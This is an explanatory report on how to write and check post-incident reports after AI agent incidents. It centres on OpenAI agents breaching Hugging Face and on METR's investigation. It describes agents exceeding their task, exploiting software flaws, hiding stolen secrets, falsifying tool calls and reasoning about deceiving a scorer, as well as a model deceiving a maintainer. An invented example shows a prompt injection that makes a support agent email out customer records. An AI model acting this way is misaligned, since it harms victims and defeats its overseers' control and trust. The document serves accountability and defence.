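Software makers need a different kind of notice because an unknown flaw found by agents puts everyone who uses the product at risk, and describing it publicly before a fix exists would help attackers. Security researchers therefore practise coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes details once users can protect themselves. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company discovers while using other firms' software, which would include flaws its agents find during a test.

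OpenAI told JFrog, the maker of Artifactory, about the first flaw on 6 July and later helped it reproduce the problems and check the fixes. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), published on 27 July, announced a fixed version of the software. JFrog had already protected its cloud customers, and it told those running their own copies to upgrade.

The public record of the flaws was still hard to follow. Several entries for Artifactory were added that day to the CVE catalogue, which numbers publicly known flaws. At least three of them credited OpenAI researchers. According to it-daily's *Before the Hugging Face Breach*, neither company had confirmed whether these were the flaws the agents had used. OpenAI had mentioned one unknown flaw, while JFrog had mentioned several. OpenAI's August report describes at least four flaws but gives a CVE number for only one, which is not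 among the three that it-daily lists.

JFrog added on 5 August that OpenAI was running "a fully patched system" less than two days after the first security event, but didn't identify that event. If it meant the takeover discovered on 5 July, the system had fixes only for known flaws, because agents used another flaw to reach the internet on 8 July. A short table would have prevented the confusion by listing each flaw's CVE number and the dates when agents first used it, the maker learned of it and it was fixed.

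Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of digital products to send a warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a flaw. The Act refers to a "malicious actor", so it is unclear whether the requirement covers an agent that attacks its own operator's systems during a test.

### Reasons for withholding

Unpatched flaws are the best but most temporary reason to withhold details. OpenAI's policy is to keep flaws in its own products private until a fix or sufficient mitigation exists. Until then, the public report can say that agents used a previously unknown flaw in outside software, and the maker and any authority that can help should receive the details. Once users have had time to install the fix, this reason no longer applies. OpenAI published its description of the Artifactory flaws about a month after JFrog announced the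 fixed version.

Protecting personal data justifies removing names, messages and images, but rarely numbers or dates. For example, OpenAI could have said when its agents posted ChatGPT users' images without identifying anyone. If a group is so small that a count might identify someone, the report can give a range.

Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information when the secret is part of the explanation. A developer can reasonably keep its training methods private, but if it blames rewards in training for an agent's behaviour, readers need a way to check that claim. The developer could publish the number of faulty tasks and how often each rewarded the behaviour, without publishing the tasks. If even that would reveal too much, an outside investigator should examine the evidence, and the report should say what the investigator saw.

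Litigation is the reason for withholding information that deserves most suspicion, because the facts a company least wants an opponent to have are often the ones readers most need. The concern is still real. A hasty admission may be wrong and can be costly, and 15 states have told OpenAI to preserve documents. Writers can reduce the risk by reporting facts without legal conclusions. "The on-call team let the test continue on 27 June" is more useful than "we were negligent", and a court may be able to obtain that fact anyway.

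Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to go further and make companies publish agents' traces, including what engineers asked for, according to The Next Web. Outsiders could then check motives and instructions. But a complete trace may contain working attacks, stolen passwords and victims' private data. A sensible minimum is to publish the full instructions, the passages that support the main conclusions, and some that count against them, so that the report doesn't look better supported than it is.

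Confidential reporting can also reduce the conflict. California exempts incident reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, starting in 2027. CISA can similarly protect information that companies submit voluntarily. Companies can therefore give an authority details that they can't publish, but readers still can't use those details to check the public account.

### Legal privilege and the Capital One ruling

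Companies often have lawyers hire the technical investigators, hoping to keep the findings out of court. In US law, attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and work-product protection covers documents that a party prepares because of litigation. Neither protection makes the underlying facts secret, so a company can't hide the time of an alert by putting it in a letter to its lawyer.

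Capital One, a US bank, tried to use the second protection to withhold a report on a 2019 breach that exposed data about some 106 million people. The bank already had a contract with Mandiant, a security firm, to help with incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement for essentially the same work, with Mandiant reporting to them. Customers who sued the bank asked for Mandiant's report.

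In May 2020 a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over Mandiant's report on the bank's data breach, and a district judge upheld the order in June. The judges considered whether Mandiant would have written a substantially similar report if nobody had expected a lawsuit, and concluded that it would have, because the bank needed to understand the breach anyway. Capital One had first paid for the work from an existing retainer that it classed as a business expense, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant.

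Other courts don't have to follow this ruling, but judges in Washington, DC, and Pennsylvania reached similar conclusions in 2021. A company has a stronger case for withholding its findings if it runs two separate investigations. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one team conduct the ordinary investigation and another help its lawyers, and a judge let it withhold most of the second team's work.

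The ordinary investigation has to be complete enough for the writer of a post-incident report to use. If only the lawyers have the full analysis, engineers may never see the recommendations. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues found in interviews that lawyers sometimes told breach investigators not to write down their findings. Leaving findings unwritten may help in court, but it makes another breach more likely.

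OpenAI says it engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, and describes the firm as one of the experts "retained to assist counsel". It doesn't say which findings CrowdStrike checked or publish the firm's conclusions. It may have good legal reasons, since relying publicly on legally protected work can weaken the protection. But a validation deserves little weight when readers can't see its scope. OpenAI could have listed the findings CrowdStrike confirmed and any it couldn't.

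### Marking what is missing

SB 53 contains a useful standard for redactions, although it applies to the safety documents developers must publish rather than to their incident reports. The developer has to describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted version for five years. A post-incident report can follow the same rule and also say who has seen the missing material and when the company will reconsider. For example:

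> We have removed two paragraphs describing a flaw in a supplier's software, because the supplier has not yet released a fix. The supplier and our outside investigator have read them. The paragraphs support our finding about how the agent reached the internet. We will publish them when a fix is available, or explain the delay by 30 September.

The sentence about the finding is important, because it tells readers which conclusion they can't check. "Redacted on legal advice" tells them almost nothing.

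Replacing a name with a label can also hide information. OpenAI calls the platform where agents stored files "Organization 1" and doesn't explain why, though it names Modal and JFrog. The platform may have asked for anonymity, which would be a reasonable explanation. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI had earlier reported limited use of four accounts on outside services. The technical report doesn't show how many of those four were at Organization 1. A list of all the affected services, with consistent labels for the anonymous ones, would let readers count them without revealing the withheld names.

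## Bringing in outside investigators

Readers have to take a redaction on trust unless someone outside the company has seen the redacted material. They also have to take much of the rest of a company's own report on trust, because the company decides which questions to ask and which records to search. Outside investigators can check those choices, but only as far as the terms of their access allow.

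A breach at Microsoft shows how much outside investigators can add. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior US officials. That September Microsoft said publicly that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. In November it acknowledged to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, that this account was inaccurate. It corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked about its plans to do so.

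Bringing in outside investigators can help even before they start work, because staff who must hand over all the relevant records have a good reason to check that the set is complete. Anthropic found its fourth incident while gathering transcripts for METR, after missing it in its own review.

Investigating a breach by an AI agent takes several kinds of expertise. Investigators have to trace the intrusion, study the model's behaviour, and examine the decisions that staff made. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* credits CrowdStrike with validating key findings, and METR and Redwood Research with assessing the models' behaviour. It names no outside reviewer for the staff's decisions, although their failure to pass on warnings was among the most important causes.

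### METR's proposal and the seven questions

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the breach, METR published a proposal for investigating AI behaviour after incidents. It agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to systematically log agents' misbehaviour and investigate the worst cases in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

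The table compares the proposal with what OpenAI agreed to. The numbers are those of the seven agreed questions.

| Question | METR's proposal | OpenAI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and were they meant for release? | Yes | 1 |
| What instructions and conditions did the agents have? | Yes | 2 |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Yes | 3 |
| How did their reasoning change during the incident? | Yes | 4 |
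| Did they try to conceal their actions? | Yes | 5 |
| Did they work together? | Yes | 6 |
| Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour? | No close equivalent | 7, at OpenAI's request |
| Was the behaviour part of a wider pattern? | Yes | Excluded |
| Would the agents have done something worse in other circumstances? | Yes | Excluded |
| How did the behaviour arise in training? | Yes | Excluded |
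| Would the planned repairs deal with the causes? | Yes | Excluded |

The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation.

The agreed questions are mostly about what the agents did and thought. The excluded questions, about why the agents behaved that way and whether it could happen again, matter more to anyone deciding whether to trust the next model. OpenAI's added question made the imbalance worse by letting METR examine how the test had contributed to the behavior but not how training had. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in some cases, which might explain why they followed one another's requests. METR reported the remark but could not investigate it. A reader who saw only METR's report could easily overestimate the role of the impossible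 tasks and underestimate the role of training.

A narrow scope is still defensible for a first investigation, though there is a risk that no fuller one will follow. METR acknowledged in its proposal that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a smaller one could give the public basic facts sooner.

OpenAI also chose the dates the investigation covered, from 26 June, when agents first gained administrator access to Artifactory, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. This left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later takeover of more of OpenAI's own systems. The cut-off also weakened the answers to the agreed questions, because METR had no transcripts from the week after 13 July and couldn't check whether agents had edited the message board before OpenAI copied it.

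### What OpenAI allowed

The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. They each spent six working days at OpenAI's offices. The original plan was for two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice. Their findings changed as the data improved.

| Visit | Evidence | State of the findings |
|---|---|---|
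| 29–31 July | About 80 selected transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board arrived late on the last day | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same material, with time to decode files and estimate when actions took place | Clearer picture of the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts, covering most of the activity on the board | History of the large joint projects, and the discovery of falsified tool calls |

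If the investigation had ended on 31 July as planned, the public would probably not have learned from it that agents had falsified parts of their own record.

On 3 August METR sent OpenAI a proposal for a wider set of records. OpenAI preferred to continue with the existing ones because collecting the rest would take much longer. METR agreed on condition that it could describe the gaps. In its next draft, METR warned that most of the activity related to the attack was missing, and OpenAI then offered a fuller set. METR's freedom to publish this limitation probably helped, because without the fuller records OpenAI would have faced a report that openly missed most of the attack.

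The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request each dataset. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth and found them forthcoming. But none of the seven questions was about how staff had handled the warnings in June.

The outside investigators also had no access to the research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it. Restricting the model this way was sensible after it had attacked another company, but it ruled out replays, which were central to METR's proposal. METR had asked to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. For the hardest questions about training, it also suggested ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data to see how the behaviour changes. OpenAI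 could still allow supervised replays on machines with no network connection.

METR took no fee, as is its usual policy, but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits that it needed for the analysis. This seems a minor conflict of interest. METR's *Updates* page reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to mid-August, and the investigators used the credits to analyze OpenAI's own transcripts. METR depends on AI companies far more for access than for money, because it can't study their unreleased models without an invitation.

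OpenAI had considerable control over the published text. The agreement let METR describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. METR's private version had more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, and METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed details of how the research model was trained and used, along with some figures.

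METR stated on the first page of its report that, except where the report says otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". This is good practice for any outside report because it lets readers tell which gaps matter. But the statement doesn't cover changes of wording, so readers can't tell whether an earlier draft was blunter. METR also edited the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, and acknowledged that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators had affected its judgement calls.

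### Was the investigation independent?

Some critics argued against calling the report independent, because OpenAI had set the questions and dates, could remove text, and would decide whether to invite METR again. Arnold and Llerena, two experts quoted by Common Dreams, wrote that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident "did so at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

Heidy Khlaaf, who left OpenAI in 2021 and is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, rejected the argument that commercial secrets prevent outside investigations. She pointed out that investigators get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also care about their intellectual property.

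METR had anticipated some of this criticism in its report. It stressed that OpenAI had shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited the investigators back to address gaps they had identified. It stood by its substantive conclusions and called the exercise "an excellent precedent".

The findings are evidence that OpenAI did not dictate them. METR published the falsified tool calls, and it disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents were mainly trying to get from Hugging Face. It also did not see OpenAI's report before publication, so OpenAI could not have asked it to match the two accounts line by line. The critics' strongest point is that OpenAI, the company under investigation, largely set the scope of the inquiry, even though METR analysed the evidence independently within it. Future investigations should provide the same access to raw reasoning without giving the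 company control over scope.

Any report that relies on outside investigators should therefore state:

- who chose the questions and dates, and what the investigators asked for but did not get;
- which records, staff and models they could examine, and for how long;
- who paid them, and what other dealings they have with the company;
- who could change the text, and whether the changes affected any conclusion;
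- whether they were free to publish a disagreement.

Most companies will find these terms harder to offer than OpenAI did. The travel company could give investigators its own logs and let them interview its engineers, but only its supplier could let them run the model or study its training. The travel company would need a clause in the supply contract, agreed before any breach, requiring the supplier to cooperate.

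Companies also have to consider the investigators' security, since transcripts can contain stolen passwords and trade secrets. On 31 August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. Having investigators work on the company's premises, as METR did at OpenAI, is still safer than sending them the evidence.

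### Boards that don't need an invitation

After a plane crash in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), not the airline, decides what to investigate. It can enter premises, take evidence and issue subpoenas. The manufacturer and airline usually supply experts, because nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but these experts only help establish the facts, and the board's own staff do the analysis. Lawyers and insurers can't take part, and the board's conclusions can't be used as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, which makes it easier for companies to be candid.

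The NTSB also controls what the companies publish during an investigation. In June 2024, it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information about a door panel that had blown off a 737 MAX, because Boeing had given reporters details that were not yet public. Under the arrangement between OpenAI and METR, by contrast, the company under investigation could remove the investigators' text.

This system has worked even though some of the evidence is confidential. The NTSB can examine trade secrets, and can publish them if safety requires it, after giving the company a chance to comment. It doesn't release cockpit voice recordings, but it publishes the parts of the transcript that it considers relevant. An AI board could treat an agent's reasoning the same way, publishing the parts it considers relevant. METR, by contrast, chose its 30 excerpts within a limit set by OpenAI.

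The Cyber Safety Review Board was the nearest equivalent for computer security, but it was much weaker. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it completed three reviews, the last on the Microsoft breach.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Cyber Safety Review Board | NTSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts an investigation? | The company, by agreement | The president or the homeland security secretary | The board, under a duty set by law |
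| Can it compel evidence? | No | No | Yes, by subpoena |
| Who are the members? | Researchers from two non-profits | Federal officials and security experts from companies | Five members whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, with no more than three from one party |
| Who controls publication? | The company can redact | The government | The board, within legal limits on some material |
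| Can it order repairs? | No | No | No, it makes recommendations |

The review board's membership created conflicts of interest. Its deputy chair was an executive at Google, a competitor of Microsoft, and had to stand aside from the Microsoft review. The board also had no protection from a change of government. In January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including this board, which had not finished investigating Chinese intrusions into US telephone companies.

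The Microsoft review shows that a board without subpoena power can still be effective if the company cooperates. But the dismissals show that a body created by executive order is easy to stop, so a statute would better protect a board for AI incidents. Arnold and Llerena want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and work with outside experts such as METR. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, had asked the government in July for something more modest, a thorough investigation supported by independent auditors.

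A board with full powers would probably be slow. The NTSB often takes a year or more to finish a major investigation, and by then an AI developer may have replaced the model several times. The NTSB partly solves this by publishing preliminary facts, usually within about a month, and leaving the causes for later. For AI, a small team could similarly report the basic facts within weeks, as METR did, and a board with legal powers could then examine training and management decisions.

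For now, the bodies that can compel OpenAI to answer questions are mainly political or legal. The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* describes an inquiry by Senator Josh Hawley and a broad investigation by 42 state attorneys general. These could uncover what staff knew in June, which METR was not asked to examine. But attorneys general look for legal violations and may settle a case without publishing the evidence, so their work is a poor substitute for a safety investigation.

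### The Anthropic and AISI incidents

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI. Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate all four incidents in Anthropic's own tests. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks, and the two organizations can extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with its investigators. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

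Training would be a particularly useful subject for outside investigators. Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in Mythos 5 but did not find a single root cause. It found examples of the reasoning in training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. METR could test this by searching the training data itself, as it proposed in July. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so researchers without an agreement can check at least part of its account.

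No findings from this investigation appear to be public yet. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. In late November, METR's list of updates included no report on the incidents, though this is weak evidence because the list also omits the published report on Hugging Face.

METR's other recent work with Anthropic shows why the redaction terms will matter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their entire review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. They expect different terms in future. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether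 METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

The review under the harsher terms lost less to redactions because it relied on a single document, while the later assessment drew on much more secret information. An incident investigation that examines training will probably also draw on a lot of secret information. METR handled the redactions well by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and it could do the same for the incidents.

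METR has since also examined one subject that its first agreement with OpenAI excluded. In October it reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring for misaligned behaviour and had found several new vulnerabilities. Such testing is a useful check on OpenAI's repairs.

Anthropic's announced agreement with METR does not cover the AISI incident, and METR's list has no report on it. In September Anthropic still planned to assess the transcripts itself, and it published the result on 23 October, the same day as AISI's follow-up investigation. AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model, so each has some reason to examine the other's part closely. AISI can ask why Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer, and Anthropic can ask why the test had open internet access. But neither is impartial about its own part, and an outside investigator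 could start with AISI's decision to keep that access as models became more capable.

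## A complete outline, a filled-in example and a check of published reports

A company can write most of a post-incident report itself, even if outsiders later check it. The outline below has twelve parts, in the order readers usually need them.

| Part | What it must establish |
|---|---|
| 1. Summary | What happened, whom it harmed, whether it has stopped and what readers should do |
| 2. Status and version | How far the investigation has got, the date of this version and what has changed since the last one |
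| 3. Roles | Who ran the agent, who supplied the model, and whether the agent exceeded its task, obeyed a hijacker or worked for an attacker |
| 4. Agent configuration and permissions | Which versions of the model and harness ran, with which instructions, and what the agent could open, change and send |
| 5. Impact | How many people, records and systems the agent reached, and what it read, changed and copied |
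| 6. Timeline | What the agent did, what staff could see and what they decided |
| 7. Evidence and its gaps | Which records support the findings, whether the agent could have altered them, and what is missing |
| 8. Causes, with confidence | What let the agent act, what led it to act, what delayed the response, and how sure the writer is of each |
| 9. Response | When the agent stopped, when its access ended, and whom the company told |
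| 10. Actions | Which repair addresses which cause, with an owner, a date and a test |
| 11. Omissions | What the writer left out, why, and which findings depend on it |
| 12. Indicators of compromise | Traces that others can search for, or how to request them |

The summary is best written last, once the numbers have stopped changing. The indicators come at the end of the report because security staff will copy them into their own tools, but anyone the agent attacked should receive them on the first day. A small company can cover all twelve parts in three or four pages.

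### An invented example: Larkfield Tents

Larkfield Tents is an invented online shop with 14 employees, and every name, time and number in its report is made up. Its support agent reads customers' messages (tickets), looks up their records and replies by email. The first five parts of the report are short:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | On 3 November 2026 our support agent emailed the records of 212 customers to an outside address after reading a ticket with a hidden instruction. We turned the agent off that day. Customers should be suspicious of any message that mentions their October orders. |
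| Status and version | Version 2, 20 November. We still do not know who sent the ticket. Version 1, on 5 November, gave 209 customers; we have since found three more in the last attachment. |
| Roles | Larkfield ran the agent on a model that it rents from a supplier. An unknown outsider hijacked it. |
| Configuration and permissions | Model version of 14 September; harness version 3.2; full instructions in the appendix. The agent could read every customer record except payment details, and could email any address. The operations manager granted both permissions on 1 June and did not review them when the model changed. |
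| Impact | The agent opened and copied 212 customers' names, email addresses, delivery addresses and October orders. It changed no records. |

The timeline gives a source for each entry:

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Tue 3 Nov, 09:12 | A ticket arrives asking Larkfield to send an order history to an accountant, with a hidden instruction underneath | Ticket log |
| 09:14 | The agent reads the ticket and starts opening records | Transcript, database log |
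| 09:17 to 09:18 | It sends the records in three emails | Transcript, mail log |
| 09:19 | The mail system sends an alert to an inbox that nobody reads | Mail log |
| 13:40 | The support lead notices the emails | Interview, chat message |
| 13:52 | The technical lead revokes the agent's credentials | Access log |
| Wed 4 Nov, 11:00 | Larkfield notifies the data protection authority | Receipt |
| 16:00 | It emails 209 customers | Mail log |
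| Mon 9 Nov, 10:00 | It emails the other three | Mail log |

**Evidence and its gaps.** The agent could not write to the database log or the mail log, and both logs match its transcript. Staff searched all 3,906 tickets the agent handled since 1 June and found no other hidden instruction. Larkfield keeps its mail log for only 90 days, so staff could check only the transcripts for 1,120 tickets from before 5 August.

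**Causes.** Two known conditions let the agent act. It could read every customer's record and email any address. The unread inbox probably delayed the response.

Staff had two explanations for what led the agent to send the records. It may have obeyed the hidden instruction. Alternatively, it may have been trying to answer the visible request, and a fault in its search tool may have misled it. When a ticket has no account number, the tool returns recent orders from every customer. To compare the explanations, staff replayed the ticket with copied data and a test mailbox:

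| Condition | Replays in which the agent sent other customers' records |
|---|---|
| Original ticket and search tool | 34 of 40 |
| Hidden instruction removed, search fault left in place | 1 of 40 |
| Search fault repaired, hidden instruction left in place | 33 of 40 |

The hidden instruction therefore probably caused the breach, and the search fault made little difference to it. But one leak in 40 replays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, so the fault could still expose records without an attacker and needs a separate fix.

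**Response.** The agent has been off since 13:52 on 3 November. The company that hosts the receiving mailbox suspended the mailbox on 5 November, but could not tell Larkfield whether anyone had downloaded the attachments. After staff have completed every action below, the operations manager will decide when to restart the agent.

| Action | Cause | Owner | Date | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the agent to the record of the customer who opened the ticket | Broad access to records | Technical lead | Done 6 November | In 50 test tickets, every request for another customer's record failed |
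| Make a person approve emails to addresses not on the customer's account | Unrestricted email | Support lead | Done 12 November | A test email waited for approval |
| Remove hidden text before the agent reads a ticket | Hidden instruction | Technical lead | Due 11 December | The original ticket reaches the agent without the instruction |
| Return no results when the account number is missing | Search fault | Technical lead | Done 5 November | A search without a number returned nothing |
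| Send mail alerts to the on-call phone | Unread inbox | Operations manager | Due 27 November | Someone answers a staged alert at 22:00 within 20 minutes |

**Omissions.** Larkfield has withheld the wording of the hidden instruction because its ticket software still lets hidden text through. The software's maker and the data protection authority have the wording, which supports the finding about the probable cause. Larkfield will publish it by 15 January 2027 or explain the delay.

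**Indicators of compromise.** Other companies can ask the technical lead for the sender's address, the receiving address and a fingerprint of the ticket. Larkfield has not published the addresses because they may belong to people whose accounts the attacker stole.

An early draft of the summary contained this sentence:

> The agent accessed a small number of customer records, and we acted quickly to secure our systems.

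The final report has a version that someone could check:

> By 09:18 UTC on 3 November, the agent had opened 212 customer records and emailed all of them to an outside address. A colleague noticed the emails at 13:40, and we revoked the agent's credentials at 13:52, more than four and a half hours after it sent the last email.

An auditor could check each figure in the rewritten version against a log. The rewritten version is also less flattering than the draft, because it includes the hours before anyone noticed the breach.

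### Four published reports checked against the outline

The table covers OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's first notice and technical timeline, AISI's public incident report from August (a shorter companion to its technical report), and Anthropic's posts from July to September. "Partial" means a reader could answer only some of the questions in the outline.

| Part | OpenAI | Hugging Face | AISI | Anthropic |
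|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Status and version | Partial | Partial | Present | Partial |
| Roles | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Configuration and permissions | Partial | Absent | Partial | Partial |
| Impact | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Timeline | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
| Evidence and its gaps | Partial | Present | Partial | Partial |
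| Causes, with confidence | Partial | Present | Present | Partial |
| Response | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Actions | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Omissions | Absent | Present | Partial | Present |
| Indicators of compromise | Absent | Partial | Absent | Partial |

Many of these marks are debatable.

**Status and version.** In its first notice, Hugging Face said it found the intrusion by correlating separate alerts. In the technical timeline eleven days later, according to noze, it acknowledged that nobody had connected the alerts while the attack was under way. Both accounts could be true if staff made the connection at the end, but Hugging Face should have added a dated note to the notice. OpenAI did not list what had changed since its Black Hat talk, and Anthropic put its largest corrections in a separate post. AISI gets the better mark because it stated what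 it had not yet established.

**Configuration and permissions.** The "absent" mark for Hugging Face is not a criticism, since a victim can't know what instructions another company gave its agents. A line reading "not held by us" would have made this clear. OpenAI had the instructions but didn't publish them. It also named the harness in its comparison tests inconsistently, as the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness of Codex, its coding tool, in another. AISI and Anthropic both described the most important flaws in their instructions, but AISI did not include the full instructions, and Anthropic published a transcript from only one of its incidents.

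**Impact.** Hugging Face earns its mark by naming the evidence for its reassurances. According to noze, Hugging Face found that agents had read an internal database without writing to it, used network logs to rule out bulk copying, and checked its published packages against their expected fingerprints. However, noze's list of confirmed access contains five datasets but not the four private code repositories that OpenAI later reported. noze also writes that Hugging Face found no unauthorised commits or branches, while OpenAI describes an edit to a private repository and a branch that was later deleted. Hugging Face may have meant that none remained.

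The other three were less exact. OpenAI wrote of "limited internal data", AISI left the details of some real-world effects to its technical report, and Anthropic did not disclose until September that a model had deleted records.

**Timeline.** OpenAI's report loses a mark because its table of events omits the two staff decisions that let the agents continue, though it includes some others. AISI's report gives dates but few times. Anthropic's account began in April until Anthropic found the January incident.

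**Evidence and its gaps.** Hugging Face was the most open about the limits of its evidence. In the passage Schneier quotes, it counted only the actions "that we were able to recover" and named the logs they came from. According to noze, it also reported that a simple search of its logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, because the agents had encoded the rest. SANS, a security training organisation, adds that the logs were full of agents' monologues and test code that resembled malicious software. Hugging Face used AI to separate real damage from this clutter, and an error rate for that work would have strengthened its report. OpenAI did not mention the gaps that METR found in the transcripts.

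**Causes, with confidence.** Hugging Face admitted its own mistakes, including a set-up error that gave a shared account administrator rights. AISI qualified its account of the causes, noting for example that the faulty instructions could not fully explain the behaviour. OpenAI described causes at length but rarely stated how sure it was of them. Anthropic had to withdraw some early claims.

**Actions.** None of the four reports earned full marks, because none gave every action an owner, a date and a test. Hugging Face did list completed steps in the past tense. In August, AISI announced that it intended to work with METR on an independent review but gave no target date, so readers can't tell whether the review is late.

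**Omissions.** OpenAI is marked "absent", the harshest rating in the table. It told readers that a separate review of its response was continuing, and it used the label "Organization 1" openly, but it never listed what it had removed or why. The notice that accompanies Hugging Face's replay of the attack does this in one sentence, which says that the replay hides live credentials, hostnames and indicators but shows the techniques as observed.

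**Indicators of compromise.** Hugging Face rates only "partial" because of that redaction, although it also published commands that defenders can study. OpenAI's report names two accounts that agents created and gives the catalogue numbers of two software flaws, which is too little to count as a list of indicators. AISI had less need for a list because it contacted the affected parties directly. Anthropic released a transcript that gives defenders some detail about one incident.

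### How outside readers judged them

Hugging Face's technical timeline impressed most of the people who wrote about it. Willison called it "extremely detailed", and noze praised its honesty about the missed alerts but noted that it still lacked independent forensic confirmation. Fortune contrasted the timeline's 23 pages with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it. The comparison was slightly unfair, because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report and promised a fuller one of its own.

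That fuller report was 37 pages long, but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it notably less technical than Hugging Face's. It didn't include any code, any of the agents' messages that OpenAI had shown at Black Hat, or the prompt the agents received. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a company can use unchanged or adapt. Forlini asked OpenAI about the prompt and got no reply.

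This is a serious omission. Readers know that the agents went far beyond their task, but can't tell how clearly OpenAI had defined the task's limits.

Several security analysts were more concerned about OpenAI's conduct. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) collected reactions from specialists who work with IANS, a security research firm. Jake Williams argued that staff knew by early July that agents were exploiting Artifactory, yet did not add monitoring to catch the next attempt, and called this "nothing short of negligence". OpenAI's own account supports the factual part of that charge, though a court would have to decide whether it amounts to negligence. The account lists measures for 5 and 6 July that removed a credential, blocked some routes and restricted requests, but none that added monitoring.

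Jessica Hebenstreit thought the report made OpenAI look worse and complained that it gave defenders little they could use. She wanted OpenAI to set up and fund a public working group on new practices. OpenAI did offer some very general advice, such as using several independent controls and having AI agents test them continually. IANS's recommendations are easier to act on. For example, it advises companies to decide in advance when an agent's unexpected behaviour becomes an incident, and to compare activity across runs.

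IANS also quotes OpenAI as writing that early signals "should have" triggered a faster response. That wording comes from the blog post OpenAI published with the technical report, which uses "could have" instead. OpenAI admits a mistake only in the blog post, since "could have" means just that a faster response was possible. A company that publishes two accounts on the same day needs to check that they match.

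OpenAI's report also quotes almost no reasoning directly. It quotes one real message from an agent, a request for a missing file on 12 May, and gives a hypothetical example of another. OpenAI writes that the models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about deceiving the scorer, but quotes none of it. By contrast, METR (2026) quotes three agents in the first figure of its report.

OpenAI reports that on-call staff advised against stopping the run on 27 June, but it doesn't explain their reasoning either. If they mistook the network scan for a normal part of the test, better training might help, but if they misjudged the risk, a stricter rule on stopping tests might be needed.

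### The case for OpenAI's restraint

OpenAI had good reasons to leave some things out. A report that explains an attack well can also help the next attacker, and Willison praised Hugging Face's timeline as a "crash-course" in modern security techniques. A fuller report from OpenAI would also have described the inside of another company's network.

*Swarm traces* shows that this danger was real. It reports that agents had used a link-shortening service to store pieces of code in almost a million web links. The researchers reassembled more than 80,000 of the agents' scripts, some of which contained Hugging Face's access keys. The links had been public for over two months, and Hugging Face had not known about this set. It had already cancelled the keys, but still asked the researchers to remove users' names and details of its infrastructure.

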